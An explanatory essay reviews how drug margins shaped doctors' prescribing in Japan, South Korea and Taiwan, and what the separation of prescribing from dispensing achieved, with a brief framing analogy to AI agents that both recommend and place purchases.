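# Separating prescribing from dispensing in South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, and the case for splitting advice from execution in AI agents

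## What did doctors earn from the drugs they prescribed?

Prescribing means deciding which drug a patient should take and authorising its supply. Dispensing means supplying the drug and taking payment for it. In most Western countries a doctor prescribes and an independent pharmacist dispenses. In much of East Asia doctors long did both, and kept whatever a drug brought in above its cost. Taiwan from 1997, South Korea in 2000 and Japan gradually from 1974 tried to move dispensing to independent pharmacists, a policy called separation. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, in *Separation of Dispensing and Prescribing Functions*, presents it as a way to improve care by letting each profession do what it knows best. Money was at least as strong a motive, since governments suspected that doctors who profited from drugs prescribed too many of them. Designers of AI agents now face a related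 choice, because one system may both recommend a purchase and place the order, and its operator may earn from the order.

### The drug margin

Insurers in all three systems paid doctors mainly by fee-for-service, meaning a separate payment for each consultation, test, procedure and drug. An official schedule sets each drug's list price. The patient pays part of it (the copayment) and the insurer pays the rest. The schedule does not fix what the doctor pays the wholesaler, so the doctor can profit by buying the drug for less. The drug margin is the total the insurer and patient pay for a drug minus what the dispenser paid for it.

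*Experts' Agency Problems* (Iizuka, 2001) reports that margins in Japan in 1995 were about 21% of the list price in large hospitals and 23% in small ones. At a margin of 22%, for example, a doctor would buy a blood-pressure tablet with a list price of 100 yen for 78 yen. If the doctor dispenses one a day for 28 days, the bill for the drug is 2,800 yen, of which a patient with a 20% copayment pays 560 and the insurer 2,240. The doctor pays the wholesaler 2,184 yen and keeps 616, in addition to the consultation fee. The doctor earns the same margin on every refill, and a second drug on the same prescription earns another. If the patient fills the prescription at an independent pharmacy, the doctor gets none of this margin.

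Why did the government not simply lower the list price to 78 yen? It tried, roughly every two years. Ogura and Hagino (2003), in *Why Do the Japanese Spend So Much on Drugs?*, set out the rule that applied to all drugs from 1992:

new list price = average market price + r × old list price

The factor r, called the "reasonable zone", was 15% in 1992. For the tablet above, the new list price is 78 + 15 = 93 yen, so a doctor who still buys at 78 yen has a margin of 15 yen, down from 22. If a manufacturer limited its discount to 15%, the list price would not fall, because 85 + 15 = 100. Manufacturers could therefore keep offering doctors a discount indefinitely, and they had good reason to because doctors chose the brand. The government narrowed the zone to 5% by 1998. *5.1 Overview*, a guide to Japanese drug pricing, describes more recent cases in which the costs of materials, labour and distribution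 have pushed the purchase price above the official one, making the margin negative.

Iizuka puts the total at $43,000 per physician in 1996. The same paper equates this with 14% of all medical spending, which is hard to believe. If drugs made up 30% of medical spending and dispensers kept 22% of that, the margin was between 6 and 7% of medical spending. The dollar figure is a rough estimate at most. Clinic owners received the margin directly, while in hospitals it went to the institution and reached salaried doctors, if at all, through their pay. Some doctors also received rebates, payments or benefits from drug suppliers for using their products, and official prices do not show these.

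### Why patients seldom objected

A patient mostly cannot tell whether a doctor is overselling, whereas a shopper can usually judge the goods. A cold clears up in a week with or without an antibiotic, so recovery doesn't show whether the prescription was needed, and a patient with high blood pressure may feel no different on the right tablet, the wrong one or none. Economists call this kind of product a credence good, a term that goes back to a 1973 article by Michael Darby and Edi Karni and means a good whose worth the buyer cannot readily judge even after using it. Iizuka compares the dispensing doctor with a mechanic who replaces brake shoes that had plenty of wear left. Both diagnose the problem and sell the remedy. Reputation is some check, because patients talk and may go elsewhere, but only as far as they can tell good advice from bad.

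Insurance also gave patients less reason to care what their drugs cost. In the period Iizuka studied, Japanese patients over 70 paid a fixed sum of about $5 a visit, so a third or fourth drug cost them nothing extra, while younger patients paid between 10 and 30% of the bill. In Iizuka's account, insurers had little reason to police doctors on their members' behalf, because they did not compete for members and could pass costs on, and they had no power to steer patients towards particular doctors or cheaper drugs.

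The best evidence on how insurance and the drug margin together affect prescribing comes from China, where hospitals also sell what their doctors prescribe. *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (Lu, 2014) reports a field experiment in top-rated Beijing hospitals. Most hospital pharmacies there could charge 15% above the wholesale price, and doctors' performance pay often depended on hospital revenue. Lu and another tester posed as relatives of a patient who lived far away, showed doctors the patient's test results and kept to a script. Lu randomly varied whether the patient had government insurance and whether the family meant to buy the drugs at the hospital or elsewhere.

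When the doctor expected the hospital to make the sale, prescriptions for insured patients cost 43% more than those for uninsured patients. Lu tested for needless treatment with one of the invented patients, whose level of triglycerides, a blood fat, was raised but not high enough for medical guidelines to recommend a drug. Doctors with a stake in the sale prescribed unneeded drugs to 64% of the insured and 40% of the uninsured. When the family planned to buy elsewhere, insurance made no difference to what doctors prescribed.

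That null result matters most because a doctor who only wanted to save uninsured patients money would have written them cheaper prescriptions wherever they bought the drugs. Lu's doctors did so only when their own hospital stood to gain, so the more expensive prescriptions for insured patients look like an attempt to earn money from drug sales. The testers knew which version of the story they were telling, and visits on behalf of an absent patient may differ from ordinary ones. Still, random assignment rules out the usual objection that insured patients are sicker or ask for more.

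### Three starting points

The three systems came to rely on the margin on drugs for different reasons. In South Korea the cause was largely fiscal. According to *Pharmaceutical Reform In South Korea And The Lessons It Provides* (Kim and Ruger, 2008), the government set low charges for treating insured patients when it introduced public health insurance in the late 1970s, and clinics and hospitals made up the lost income by selling drugs and uninsured services. Pharmacists also had a conflict of interest. They listened to a customer's complaint, chose a remedy and sold it, with no prescription needed except for some illegal items such as opiates. Both professions were known for handing out antibiotics too freely, and before the reform the country ranked highest in the world for penicillin resistance. Separation would therefore have to end both drug sales by doctors and prescribing by pharmacists.

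Taiwan introduced universal insurance in March 1995. The insurer paid for drugs only when a doctor dispensed them, so patients had little reason to visit a pharmacy. For small prescriptions, which made up about 90% of claims, it paid a flat NT$30 per day of medicine, whichever drugs the doctor supplied. Unofficial estimates put profit at half of drug fees. At that rate, a three-day supply would have earned the doctor about NT$45 (roughly US$1.40) of the NT$90 fee, plus a dispensing fee of NT$10. Unlike Japan's percentage margin, the flat rate let doctors keep more when they supplied cheaper drugs, but they earned nothing from it if they supplied none. From 1997 to 1999, as separation was starting in the first cities, about 97% of outpatient visits ended with a drug. In Taiwan Today, Hsiao Mei-ling of the health department recalled a survey from before 1995 which found that doctors quite commonly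 combined four or five kinds of drug.

Japan had the longest history of the three, including a separation law that failed. The Meiji government, which was remaking Japanese medicine on Western lines, ordered separation in 1874. According to *葫蘆裡賣什麼藥*, a talk by the historian 劉士永 (Liu Shiyung) on pharmacies under Japanese rule, it let private practitioners dispense again ten years later, citing "different social conditions and the historical heritage of herb medicine". The new medical association, founded in 1916 and led by private practitioners, lobbied to keep this right, and Japan carried the same arrangement to its colony Taiwan. Supporters of dispensing by doctors also defended it on principle, as a way to keep commerce out of medicine, according to *Physicians' conflicts of interest in Japan and the United States* (Rodwin and Okamoto, 2000). Pharmacists lost standing under the arrangement,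 and Murata (1991) complained that they worked only as distributors of drugs. In 1995 doctors still dispensed 80% of prescription drugs in Japan.

Reformers pointed above all to drugs' share of health spending, which was about 30% in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, against an average of 10–14% in the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, where most members kept prescribing and dispensing separate. The gap is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Kim and Ruger give 31% for South Korea, but Taiwan's insurance statistics for 1997 imply about 25%. For Japan in 1993, Ogura and Hagino report 29.5% on Japanese figures and only 22.1% in the OECD's own data, which put France at 16.8%. The share can also be high because other care is cheap, as it was where governments held down consultation fees. Iizuka's figures show a much narrower gap as a share of GDP, with Japan spending 1.6% on pharmaceuticals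 in 1994 and the United States 1.3% in 1996.

### Why doctors came to sell medicine, and why reform came when it did

The economist Karen Eggleston has given the fullest explanation of why doctors sold medicine, first for China in *Incentives in China's Healthcare Delivery System* (Eggleston, 2008) and then for the whole region in *Prescribing institutions* (Eggleston, 2011). She rejects the idea that the practice is simply backward. In the herbal traditions of East Asia, the medicine was the treatment, and custom held it improper to charge for diagnosis, which was considered a humane act, so doctors lived by what they sold. There were no patents to protect a new remedy, so a doctor could keep its formula secret only by mixing and selling it in house. Slow travel also made a second trip to buy medicine a burden for patients, and buying from the doctor gave them some assurance of quality.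 Eggleston retells a story, written down in 809, about a Chinese official who bought his prescribed ingredients at a market and felt worse. His doctor looked through the dregs and found a piece of taro.

Her model sets these advantages against the cost of overprescribing. Let Q be the patient's benefit from careful treatment, b the reward the patient pays for it, and β the extra the patient ends up paying for drugs that do no good. Let Ω be the cost of making and enforcing a separation law, and T the added cost to patients of visiting a pharmacy as well. In the simplest version the combined gain to doctor and patient is:

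- where the doctor dispenses, bQ − (b² + β²)/2
- under separation, bQ − b²/2 − Ω − T

The squared terms are the cost of the doctor's effort on good care (b²/2) and on generating sales (β²/2). Subtracting one line from the other shows that dispensing by doctors is better as long as β²/2 is smaller than Ω + T. A poor society with weak courts, bad roads and few effective drugs easily meets this condition.

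Two forces push β past the point where reform is worthwhile. Better medicine gives doctors more, and more expensive, things to oversell. Insurance removes the limit set by what patients can afford, so universal coverage raises the possible β all at once. But T also grows with habit, because people whose families have always come home from the doctor with medicine feel its absence as a loss. The arrangement therefore becomes harder to change, and the waste can grow large before reform is worthwhile. The dates loosely fit this account. South Korea reached universal coverage in 1989 and separated prescribing from dispensing in 2000. Taiwan reached universal coverage in 1995 and began separation in 1997. Japan reached it in 1961 and began raising the reward for outside prescriptions in 1974.

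Lags of eleven, two and thirteen years make for a weak forecast, and Japan's law of 1874 came long before any universal insurance. The law's reversal, and the medical association's later defence of that reversal, suggest that organised doctors mattered as much as the balance of costs. Eggleston's later article does include interest groups. More questionably, the model assumes that patients who return often enough eventually work out how much their doctor overprescribes. If drugs are a credence good, many patients never will, and overprescribing could last longer than the model predicts.

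The reforms differed in how strictly they required prescribing and dispensing to be separated. Taiwan's main concession was to let clinics employ on-site pharmacists and so keep the margin on drugs.

| System | Start | Compulsory or voluntary | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | March 1997, phased in by region | Compulsory | Clinics with an on-site pharmacist may go on dispensing; hospitals, which already had pharmacists, carried on as before |
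| South Korea | July 2000, nationwide | Compulsory | Hospitals may still dispense to inpatients |
| Japan | 1974, gradually, through higher fees for prescribing | Voluntary | None needed, since any doctor may choose to keep dispensing |

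## How does a profit on drugs change what a doctor prescribes?

Chen, Gertler and Yang (2013), in *Moral Hazard and Economies of Scope in Physician Ownership*, offer a simple model of what happens when a reform takes the drug margin away. Their doctor recommends two services and profits from both. Drugs fall under the reform, while services such as scans do not. The doctor's income from the two is

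Y = N × [π₁s₁(w₁) + π₂s₂(w₂)]

Here N is the number of patients, π the margin on one unit of a service, s the quantity provided and w the amount of overtreatment, which is zero when patients get what they clinically need. The subscript 1 stands for drugs and 2 for scans.

Overtreating brings in money, but the doctor dislikes doing it, perhaps out of conscience or for fear of losing patients. The discomfort depends on the total amount of unneeded care, counting drugs and scans together. The doctor therefore adds unneeded care until the income from one more unit no longer outweighs the added discomfort.

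If the drug margin, π₁, falls to zero, an unneeded drug still causes the doctor discomfort but no longer earns anything, so the doctor stops prescribing it. Because the doctor is now overtreating less in total, one more unneeded scan causes less discomfort than before. It still earns the same profit, so the doctor orders more scans.

As an invented example, suppose one more unneeded unit of either service earns 12 − w, where w is the number of unneeded units of that service, and the discomfort it causes equals the total number of unneeded units across both services. Before the reform, the doctor provides four unneeded drugs and four unneeded scans, because 12 − 4 = 8 and 4 + 4 = 8. Afterwards, the doctor provides no unneeded drugs and six unneeded scans, because 12 − 6 = 6. The two additional scans offset half of the reduction in drugs, but they don't appear in the drug bill. If the profit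 on each additional scan did not fall as the number of scans grew, the doctor would replace every unneeded drug with a scan.

None of this applies to a clinic that can keep its margin by hiring a pharmacist. The model also assumes that doctors overprescribe only for profit, so that a doctor with no margin prescribes exactly what patients need. That assumption is surely too strong, since doctors who don't sell drugs also overprescribe antibiotics. And the model treats drugs as a single product with a single margin, when a doctor chooses among dozens.

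### Whether to prescribe, how much, and which product

A margin can influence whether the doctor prescribes a drug at all, how much of it the patient takes, and which product the patient gets. Ogura and Hagino separated the three in Japanese insurance claims. For each group of similar drugs they wrote the average cost per patient as

chance of receiving a drug from the group × average of (price × daily quantity × days)

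where the average gives each product a weight equal to how often doctors chose it. Their claims run from 1994 to 1996 and include one official price cut, in 1996.

| Source of change in drug cost per patient | 1994–95, no price cut | 1995–96, price cut |
|---|---|---|
| Official prices | none | −7.7% |
| Whether: chance of receiving a drug | +1.7% | −7.0% |
| How much: daily quantity | −0.7% | +0.2% |
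| How much: number of days | +1.5% | −0.1% |
| Which: switching between products | +5.4% | +7.0% |
| Unexplained | −2.8% | −2.2% |
| Total | +5.1% | −9.7% |

Doctors hardly changed the daily quantity in either year, but they moved patients to more expensive products with or without a price cut. In ten large drug groups, which made up nearly 40% of drug costs, the price cut lowered costs by 3.3% and two years of switching raised them by 3.4%. Ogura and Hagino blame the generous list prices that regulators gave to new drugs, which left manufacturers plenty of room to offer doctors a discount. The 7% fall in the chance of receiving a drug also fits the overtreatment model, if the price cut narrowed margins, but that figure comes from a single year.

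Doctors may have switched to the newer drugs because they were better, and a breakdown of costs can't rule that out. So Ogura and Hagino also estimated how doctors chose among 729 products in nine drug groups. They took account of the patient's age, sex, insurance and main illness, the type of clinic or hospital, the patient's share of the cost, and the margin. The margin had a statistically significant effect in 19 of 20 equations. They then used the estimates to simulate drug costs with every margin set to zero and list prices unchanged. Simulated costs fell by 19% when they modelled doctors as choosing between chemical classes, and by 45% when they modelled them as choosing between price bands.

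The two estimates use the same data to answer the same question but differ by more than a factor of two, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Its statistical significance is also overstated. For blood-pressure drugs, the regression counts 8,445 sampled records as 1.2 million because each record stands for many others in the population, which makes the estimates look roughly twelve times as precise as they are. Even after correcting for this, the margin's effect on the choice of blood-pressure drug is clearly statistically significant.

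### Blood-pressure drugs in Japan

Iizuka dealt more carefully with the possibility that profitable drugs are also good ones. The study, a 2001 working paper published in a journal in 2007, covers 44 brands of blood-pressure drug sold in Japan between 1991 and 1997. The government does not publish what doctors pay for each drug, but Iizuka could calculate it from the pricing formula, since the old and new list prices and the reasonable zone are all public. Most of the brands cost 100 to 250 yen a day, of which the doctor kept 10 to 30 yen.

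A plain chart of the 1997 figures seems to clear the doctors, because brands with lower margins had larger market shares. But it mixes together drugs of different quality, price and age. Iizuka therefore assumed that the doctor picks, for each patient, the option with the highest value of

λ × doctor's margin + τ × patient's benefit

The patient's benefit depends on how well the drug works, its side effects, how often it must be taken and what the patient pays. The doctor can also prescribe no drug. The doctor ignores profit if λ is zero and ignores the patient if τ is zero. Iizuka estimated both from the brands' market shares and found that both were positive. Doctors favoured drugs with higher margins and drugs that were cheaper for the patient.

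For patients under 70, who paid about 20% of the cost, a doctor would accept up to 79 cents of extra expense for the patient in return for a dollar of extra profit. Doctors therefore gave a patient's money more weight than their own, valuing a patient's dollar at about $1.27 of theirs. But 79 cents from the patient meant $3.90 on the total bill, and the insurer paid the difference. For patients over 70, who paid a fixed sum per visit, the doctor would add $40 to the bill for the same dollar of profit.

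In Iizuka's simulation, eliminating the margin while keeping list prices unchanged would have reduced the volume of blood-pressure drugs by 14% and spending on them by 21%. Spending would have fallen more than volume because doctors would have chosen cheaper products. Insurance mattered nearly as much as the margin. If doctors had been as careful with older patients' money as with younger patients' money, volume would have fallen by 13% and spending by 17%, even with the margin in place. Both changes together would have cut spending by 38%.

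The simulation holds manufacturers' prices and promotion fixed, and it leaves out the scans and operations that doctors might turn to instead. Its results are not forecasts, and Iizuka does not present them as such. The estimated fall in volume also depends on how many people Iizuka assumes could have been taking blood-pressure drugs. With one-fifth fewer potential patients, the fall shrank to 11%.

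Iizuka expects the effect to be larger for drugs that don't treat high blood pressure, because patients with high blood pressure keep coming back and a doctor has reason to keep their trust. That reasoning holds only if repeat visits help patients judge the prescription, and they may not help with a credence good.

### When the cheaper version pays better

When the margin is a percentage of the price, a doctor earns more from expensive drugs. At a discount of 20%, the doctor makes 50 yen on a drug listed at 250 yen and 20 yen on one listed at 100 yen. The brands in Iizuka's study generally followed this pattern. Ogura and Hagino found exceptions in which the most expensive drug in a group was the newest and most used but not the most profitable. They suggest that manufacturers discount new drugs less because, under the pricing formula, a deep discount soon lowers the list price.

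A doctor can also earn more on a generic, a copy of a brand-name drug whose patent has expired, if the discount is large enough. In the 2000s a new generic in Japan started at 70% of the brand's list price, so its maker had to offer a percentage discount more than 1.43 times the brand's (1 ÷ 0.7) to give the doctor a larger margin. Suppose the brand has a list price of 100 yen and a discount of 10%, and the generic has a list price of 70 yen and a discount of 30%. The doctor makes 10 yen on the brand and 21 yen on the generic.

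Generic makers have good reason to discount this deeply, because many of them sell the same substance and compete for the doctor's choice, while the brand usually has one maker. *Generic substitution, financial interests, and imperfect agency* (Rischatsch, Trottmann and Zweifel, 2013) makes this argument for Switzerland, where doctors who dispense also prescribe more generics.

In Japan, the generic's profit advantage soon shrinks. *Physician Agency and Adoption of Generic Pharmaceuticals* (Iizuka, 2012) examined 40 drugs that had both brand-name and generic versions. The list prices of the generics fell by an average of 28% in the first pricing period after they entered the market and 22% in the next, compared with 11% and 6% for the brands. After five periods of such cuts, the generic in the example lists at about 25 yen and the brand at 73. With the same discounts of 30% and 10%, the doctor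 now earns 7.5 yen on the generic and 7.3 yen on the brand, so there is almost no financial reason to prefer the generic.

This second study used insurance claims that followed individual patients over time. Of the 361,954 observations, 28% were for generics. The claims covered both clinics that dispensed drugs and clinics that sent patients to a pharmacy, which allows a useful check, because the margin should matter only to a doctor who receives it. In one set of estimates, which Iizuka reports in an appendix, a larger margin on the generic made dispensing clinics more likely to choose it. In the other clinics, the estimated response was about a seventh as large and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two kinds of clinic is only weakly significant, but it is in the direction expected if profit influences prescribing.

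In the same estimates, doctors at dispensing clinics gave more weight than other doctors to what the patient would have to pay. Iizuka found that doctors overall often neglected patients' costs, which helps to explain why so few patients got the cheaper version. The suggested reason for the difference is that doctors who buy and sell drugs know their prices, while other doctors may not. Iizuka also considered whether dispensing clinics favored cheaper drugs because they tie up less money in stock, and found no support for this. If the first explanation is right, separation has a drawback that the overtreatment model leaves out, since a doctor who stops selling drugs may also stop noticing their prices.

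Taiwan's doctors also responded to the margin when they chose between brands and generics. Liu, Yang and Hsieh (2009), in *Financial incentives and physicians' prescription decisions*, studied prescriptions for patients with diabetes. They concluded that doctors and hospitals switched to generics mainly to earn a larger margin rather than to save money, and that little of the gain reached insurers and patients. Rischatsch and colleagues point out that, in these results, doctors replaced cheap brands with generics more often than they replaced expensive ones. A doctor trying to save money would have replaced the expensive brands first, but those brands earned doctors the most.

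Some of the Taiwanese evidence is less clear. *Physicians as Double Agents in a Universal Health Care System*, a conference paper, found that doctors were more likely to prescribe a generic when the price gap between it and the brand was larger. Doctors may have cared about the cost to others, or the generics with the largest price gaps may also have had the highest profit margins. List prices alone can't show which explanation is right.

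In Japan, pharmacists have since largely taken over the choice between versions of a drug. Doctors now often prescribe by the name of the active ingredient, and fewer than 5% of prescriptions forbid substitution, according to *Paying More at Fixed Prices* (Kakehi and Ibuka, 2026). Pharmacies earn a bonus for dispensing a high share of generics, which in 2020 was worth up to 280 yen a prescription on top of a basic fee of 400 yen. The bonus is the same whether they choose a cheap generic or an expensive one.

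In 2021 the government halted production at Nichi-Iko, a large generic manufacturer, after inspectors found violations in its factories. Spending by patients who had been taking its products rose by up to 21%. Some temporarily switched to brand-name drugs, but most of the increase came from a lasting switch to higher-priced generics. Kakehi and Ibuka think the design of the bonus helps explain why that switch lasted. But a shortage also limits what a pharmacist can buy, so this is weaker evidence about motives than the comparison of dispensing with non-dispensing clinics.

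### Habit, belief and patient demand

Ogura and Hagino write that many Japanese doctors strongly deny that money has any influence on their choice of drug. A doctor may prescribe the same product for years out of habit, sincerely believe it is the best one, or give patients what they ask for. All three happen, and the studies account for them unevenly.

Habit is the easiest influence on prescribing to measure, and it is strong. In Iizuka's generic study, a patient whose last prescription was for the generic was about 52 percentage points more likely to get the generic again. Individual doctors also had lasting preferences for one version or the other. Rischatsch and colleagues report that Hellerstein found much the same in 1998 among American doctors, who had no margin to gain. Yet Iizuka still found that the margin had an effect after allowing for both past choices and doctors' preferences.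 These adjustments may understate that effect, because a doctor who first chose a brand for its margin and then kept prescribing it would appear in the data to be acting out of habit.

Doctors may instead have chosen drugs because they believed in them, and this is harder to rule out. Iizuka's blood-pressure study controls for dosage, side effects, approved uses and time on the market. One version also compares each brand only with itself over time, which removes constant differences in quality between brands. A brand's reputation could still change, so Iizuka used only the part of the margin that could be predicted from the number and characteristics of competing drugs, assuming that these are unrelated to the brand's own reputation. This assumption is reasonable because a new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, so its maker cannot time its launch around a rival's reputation with doctors.

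A more serious gap is that Iizuka had no figures on promotion. Companies that offer large discounts may also send more sales representatives, in which case the sales visits explain some of the apparent effect of the margin. Ogura and Hagino made no comparable correction for unmeasured quality, which is one more reason to prefer Iizuka's smaller numbers. For antibiotics, Ogura and Hagino did find that doctors favoured newer drugs as well as more profitable ones, so novelty probably influenced prescribing too.

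The main weakness of the claims data is that they do not record what patients asked for. Japanese patients may simply like medicine more than others do, and Iizuka concedes that this could account for some of the country's high consumption. Patient demand is less able to explain why doctors would favour one blood-pressure brand over a near-identical one with a smaller margin, since few patients know the margins or have reason to ask for the more profitable brand. On the decision whether to prescribe at all, the best evidence is Lu's experiment in Beijing, where the testers asked for no particular drug, so patients' requests cannot explain what the doctors did. No one has run the same test on doctors in Japan, Taiwan or South Korea.

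## What happened in Taiwan, where clinics could keep dispensing by hiring a pharmacist?

Taiwan's reform comes close to a direct test of how doctors prescribe when they lose the profit on drugs, because it took that profit from some clinics and left it with others in the same cities. Since March 1997, two years after national health insurance began, Article 102 of the Pharmaceutical Affairs Act has allowed doctors with the proper equipment to dispense their own prescriptions only in remote areas without a pharmacist or when the need is urgent.

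Officials applied the policy first in Taipei and Kaohsiung, then in Taichung and Chiayi in March 1998, and in most of the island by the end of 2000. They started with areas that had at least one pharmacy for every three clinics. (Chen and colleagues give the condition as one pharmacy per 500 residents, which can't be right, because Taiwan's 23 million people would have needed 46,000 pharmacies. *Pharmacist Workforce at Primary Care Clinics* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports only 8,219 in 2016.) Remote places stayed exempt, sometimes clinic by clinic. The official list for Miaoli County exempts a whole mountain township and several named clinics elsewhere, including one for a car maker's employees.

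At the same time, the government raised the consultation fee by NT$25 (US$0.80) to make up for doctors' lost drug income, and doubled the dispensing fee from NT$10 to NT$20 to encourage pharmacies to dispense. Before the change, a clinic collected NT$100 for a three-day supply of medicine, including the dispensing fee. If the patient now went to a pharmacy, the pharmacy collected NT$110 and the doctor an extra NT$25, so the same treatment cost NT$35 more. If the doctor stopped prescribing, the visit cost NT$75 less than before, even with the higher consultation fee. On these figures, the system saved money only if doctors stopped prescribing at more than about a third of visits.

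### How doctors won the exemption

Doctors had fought the plan for years. Shortly before it took effect, they threatened to leave the national insurance programme, according to The Pharma Letter. Chang Poya, the head of the health department, proposed a compromise that would let doctors keep dispensing for the first year at clinics with fewer than 20 patients a day, and to children under three. About 30% of clinics would have qualified.

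The final rules let doctors keep dispensing in many more cases. They could still dispense to patients under 3 or over 65, to pregnant women, and to anyone with a complaint on a long list that ranged from poisoning and delirium to headache and toothache. A clinic could also keep dispensing to everyone if it hired a pharmacist. The doctors' supporters argued that hospitals had always been able to hire pharmacists, so clinics should be able to as well. Chen, Lee and colleagues call the result a "dual track system", in which pharmacists may work either in independent pharmacies or for doctors.

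A doctor who hires a pharmacist has the same financial incentive to prescribe as before the reform. If profit influences prescribing, the reform should have changed prescribing only at clinics without a pharmacist.

### Four cities, three months before and after

Chen and colleagues compare their results with those of an early evaluation by Chou and colleagues (2003). It covers every clinic visit in six cities between December 1996 and June 1998, a total of 55.23 million claims, but leaves out hospitals. Four of the cities had begun separation, while Hsinchu and Tainan, where doctors had been prescribing at much the same rate, had not.

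Clinics took up the exemption at once. Almost none in the four cities had employed a pharmacist before the reform, and 64% did afterwards. To measure the reform's effect on clinics that didn't hire one, Chou and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. A before-and-after comparison would have mixed the reform's effect with other changes between winter and spring and with the general rise in drug spending.

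| Drug spending per visit (US$) | Dec 1997–Feb 1998 | Apr–June 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taichung and Chiayi, clinics without a pharmacist | 3.44 | 2.29 | −1.15 |
| Hsinchu and Tainan, all clinics | 3.31 | 3.36 | +0.05 |

Spending in Hsinchu and Tainan rose by 5 cents, so without the reform it would presumably have risen by about 5 cents in Taichung and Chiayi too. It fell by US$1.15 instead. The estimated effect is −1.15 − 0.05 = −US$1.20 a visit. Chou and colleagues, who worked from unrounded figures, report −US$1.21, a fall of 36%. The same calculation gives the other results:

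| Estimated effect of the reform | Taipei and Kaohsiung, no pharmacist | Taipei and Kaohsiung, on-site pharmacist | Taichung and Chiayi, no pharmacist | Taichung and Chiayi, on-site pharmacist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits without a prescription | +15 points | +0.5 points | +28 points | +0.5 points |
| Drug spending per visit | −US$0.38 (−12%) | −US$0.05 | −US$1.21 (−36%) | +US$0.04 |

None of the four estimated changes for clinics with a pharmacist is statistically distinguishable from zero, while all four for the other clinics are. Chou and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger in Taichung and Chiayi either because officials had learned from the first year or because those cities had more general clinics, which may find it easier than specialists to change what they prescribe. They could not test either explanation.

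Almost all of the saving came from visits at which the doctor now prescribed nothing. In Taichung and Chiayi, the share of visits at which the doctor prescribed a drug fell from 96% to 67% at clinics without a pharmacist. Dividing spending per visit by that share gives the cost of each visit with a drug, which fell only from about US$3.58 to US$3.40. In Taipei and Kaohsiung, that cost rose from about US$3.37 to US$3.64. The flat daily fee for small prescriptions helps explain this pattern, because it rewarded doctors for prescribing something rather than for choosing an expensive drug.

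Many of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, since about half of all outpatient visits in Taiwan were for colds or flu. The claims data cannot confirm this, because clinics did not have to report which drugs they supplied in small prescriptions until August 1999. Drug spending also covers only drugs that were dispensed, so a prescription that the patient never took to a pharmacy would look like a saving.

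A more serious difficulty is that clinics chose whether to hire a pharmacist. The doctors who earned the most from drugs had the most reason to hire one, and they might have responded differently if the law had forced them to give up the margin. Chou and colleagues repeated the analysis with only clinics that had more than 800 visits a month, to make the groups more alike. The results in Taichung and Chiayi barely changed, but those in Taipei and Kaohsiung shrank by about half.

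### Why total spending did not fall

Relative to the comparison cities, total spending per visit at clinics without a pharmacist rose by US$0.55 in Taipei and Kaohsiung and fell by US$0.72 in Taichung and Chiayi. Neither change is statistically significant. Chou and colleagues attribute these results to the government's fee increases and report no sign that doctors made up for lost income with more tests or visits.

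Higher consultation and dispensing fees offset the saving on drugs in Taipei and Kaohsiung, where they added US$0.39 a visit and the saving was US$0.38. In Taichung and Chiayi, fees added US$0.42, which offset only about a third of the US$1.21 saved. The remaining saving there is hard to detect only because spending on tests and treatment varies so much between clinics. Because of this variation, the data also cannot rule out that doctors ordered more tests. In both pairs of cities, the margin of error on treatment spending is wide enough to include an increase as large as the whole saving on drugs.

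Chou and colleagues also multiplied their two estimates by 170 million visits a year and calculated that closing the exemption would save Taiwan between US$64 million and US$206 million in drug costs. They did not subtract the higher fees, which at about US$0.40 a visit would come to nearly US$70 million, more than the lower savings figure.

### The whole country over three years

Chen and colleagues studied the same reform over a longer period and across the island. Their data are a random 0.2% of outpatient claims from 1997 to 2000, and their main estimates use 871,319 visits to 8,821 doctors. They also used a different comparison, between clinics that had no pharmacist before the reform and clinics in the same municipality that already had one, so a local epidemic or economic change would affect both groups. They excluded patients whose age exempted them from the rule, and adjusted for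 each patient's age, sex and diagnosis and for lasting differences between doctors.

| Clinics | Drug spending | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| No pharmacist before or after the reform | −7.1% | −1.8% |
| No pharmacist before, whether or not they later hired one | −5.2% | −1.3% |
| All clinics | −1.7% | −0.5% |

The published version, *Physician ownership of complementary medical services* (2016), gives 2.1% instead of 1.7%. The higher figure is consistent with the paper's other numbers, since clinics that started without a pharmacist treated about 40% of patients, and 40% of 5.2% is 2.1%. With either figure, the exemption reduced a modest effect to a very small one.

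Doctors who lost the margin ordered slightly more diagnostic tests, as the overtreatment model predicts. The share of visits with a test rose by half a percentage point, from about 3%. At roughly NT$230 a test, that added just over NT$1 to the average visit, offsetting only about a fifth of the roughly NT$6 saved on drugs.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether patients benefited from the exemption, since an on-site pharmacist might make it easier to collect medicine or sort out a problem with the doctor. Before the reform, patients with diabetes or high blood pressure had their medicine on around 60% of days. That share did not change significantly when patients had to use an outside pharmacy. Emergency visits and hospital stays also did not change significantly, either in the 30 days after a respiratory infection or over 360 days in patients with diabetes or high blood pressure.

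These results count against the exemption, but the evidence on hospital stays is weak. About 16% of the diabetic patients were hospitalized within the year. The margin of error on the reform's effect was about 6 percentage points either way, so a change that doctors would consider important could easily have gone undetected.

Another set of estimates suggests that the exemption may have added to costs. Clinics might have hired pharmacists because their business was already changing, so Chen and colleagues used each clinic's size before the reform to predict whether it would hire one. With this method, they estimated that total spending rose by 2.3% at clinics that hired a pharmacist. They suggest that having a pharmacist let clinics sell kinds of drugs they had previously had to leave to pharmacies. Their main estimates show no such rise in spending, so this is only a possibility.

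### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the fall in drug spending at clinics without a pharmacist range from 7% to 36%. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to their study's longer period, wider coverage and fuller adjustment for differences between patients and doctors. They add that about three months was too little time for clinics to finish hiring, but this can't explain the 7.1% figure, which applies only to clinics that never hired.

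Time explains part of the gap. When Chou and colleagues extended their window in Taipei and Kaohsiung to nine months, the saving shrank from US$0.38 to US$0.29 a visit. The smaller saving is about 9%, already close to 7.1%. They suspected that some doctors had begun making arrangements with outside pharmacies.

Time is a poor explanation for the two studies' different findings on how often doctors prescribed. Visits without a prescription were still up by 14 percentage points after nine months in Taipei and Kaohsiung, whereas Chen and colleagues found a rise of only 2.1 points nationwide. In their data, most of the saving came from cheaper prescriptions, the opposite of what happened in the four cities. The samples make the gap harder to explain, because Chou and colleagues included patients exempt from the rule, which should have made their estimates smaller.

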